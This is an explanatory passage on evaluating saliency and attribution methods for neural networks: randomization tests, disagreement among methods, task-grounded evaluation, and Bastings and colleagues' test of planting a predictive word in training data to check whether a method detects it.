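RISE and a version of Attention Rollout that uses gradients did well when Angelakis altered the input according to their maps. Angelakis interpreted these results cautiously because the cosine similarity between their maps before and after randomization was close to 1. Yet Angelakis had excused the same high cosine in the network's own map because its highest-scoring patches had changed. The same reasoning should have applied to RISE, whose highest-scoring patches had changed slightly more.

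### Judging explanations by their task

Even a well-run randomization test cannot show which of several passing methods to use, because their maps can all depend on the weights and still differ on which parts of the input mattered. Sarpong and Commey cite research by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues in which six methods explained the same predictions, and the median rank correlation between their explanations was below 0.5.

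One response is to judge an explanation by whether it helps with a particular task. The 2018 paper already contained part of this idea, since it rejected a method only for tasks that depend on what the method ignores. A year earlier, Been Kim, a co-author of that paper, and Finale Doshi-Velez had divided evaluations into three kinds. Functionally grounded evaluations involve no people, human-grounded ones use simplified tasks with non-experts, and application-grounded ones use real tasks with experts. Randomization tests are functionally grounded, as are most evaluations of saliency methods. Sarpong and Commey consider studies of real tasks often the most relevant to decisions, but such studies are rare because they are expensive, and they often involve too few people to detect a difference.

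A tester can check whether a saliency method is useful for debugging by creating a fault and seeing whether the method finds it. Jasmijn Bastings and colleagues proposed such a procedure for text classifiers. The tester adds a word to the training texts so that the word predicts the label, confirms that the trained network relies on it, and checks whether the saliency method ranks it near the top. A random ranking would put the word first in a 20-word sentence 5% of the time, which gives a baseline that the 2018 test lacked.

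This procedure tests only for faults that the tester thought of. A method that marks any unusual word can also score well, whatever the network has learned. To rule that out, the tester could train a second network on data where the added word gives no clue to the label, then compare the two networks' maps, much as in the label randomization test.

Some newer uses of attribution scores don't require a person to look at them. *Playing the network backward* describes research that uses the scores to correct a vision model's reliance on misleading clues, to steer language models towards instructions or evidence, and to find the parts of a network that produce a behaviour. If the scores barely depend on the weights, a correction based on them may target the wrong part of the input or network. Developers can measure success directly by checking whether the unwanted behaviour has stopped and the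 model still does its other tasks.
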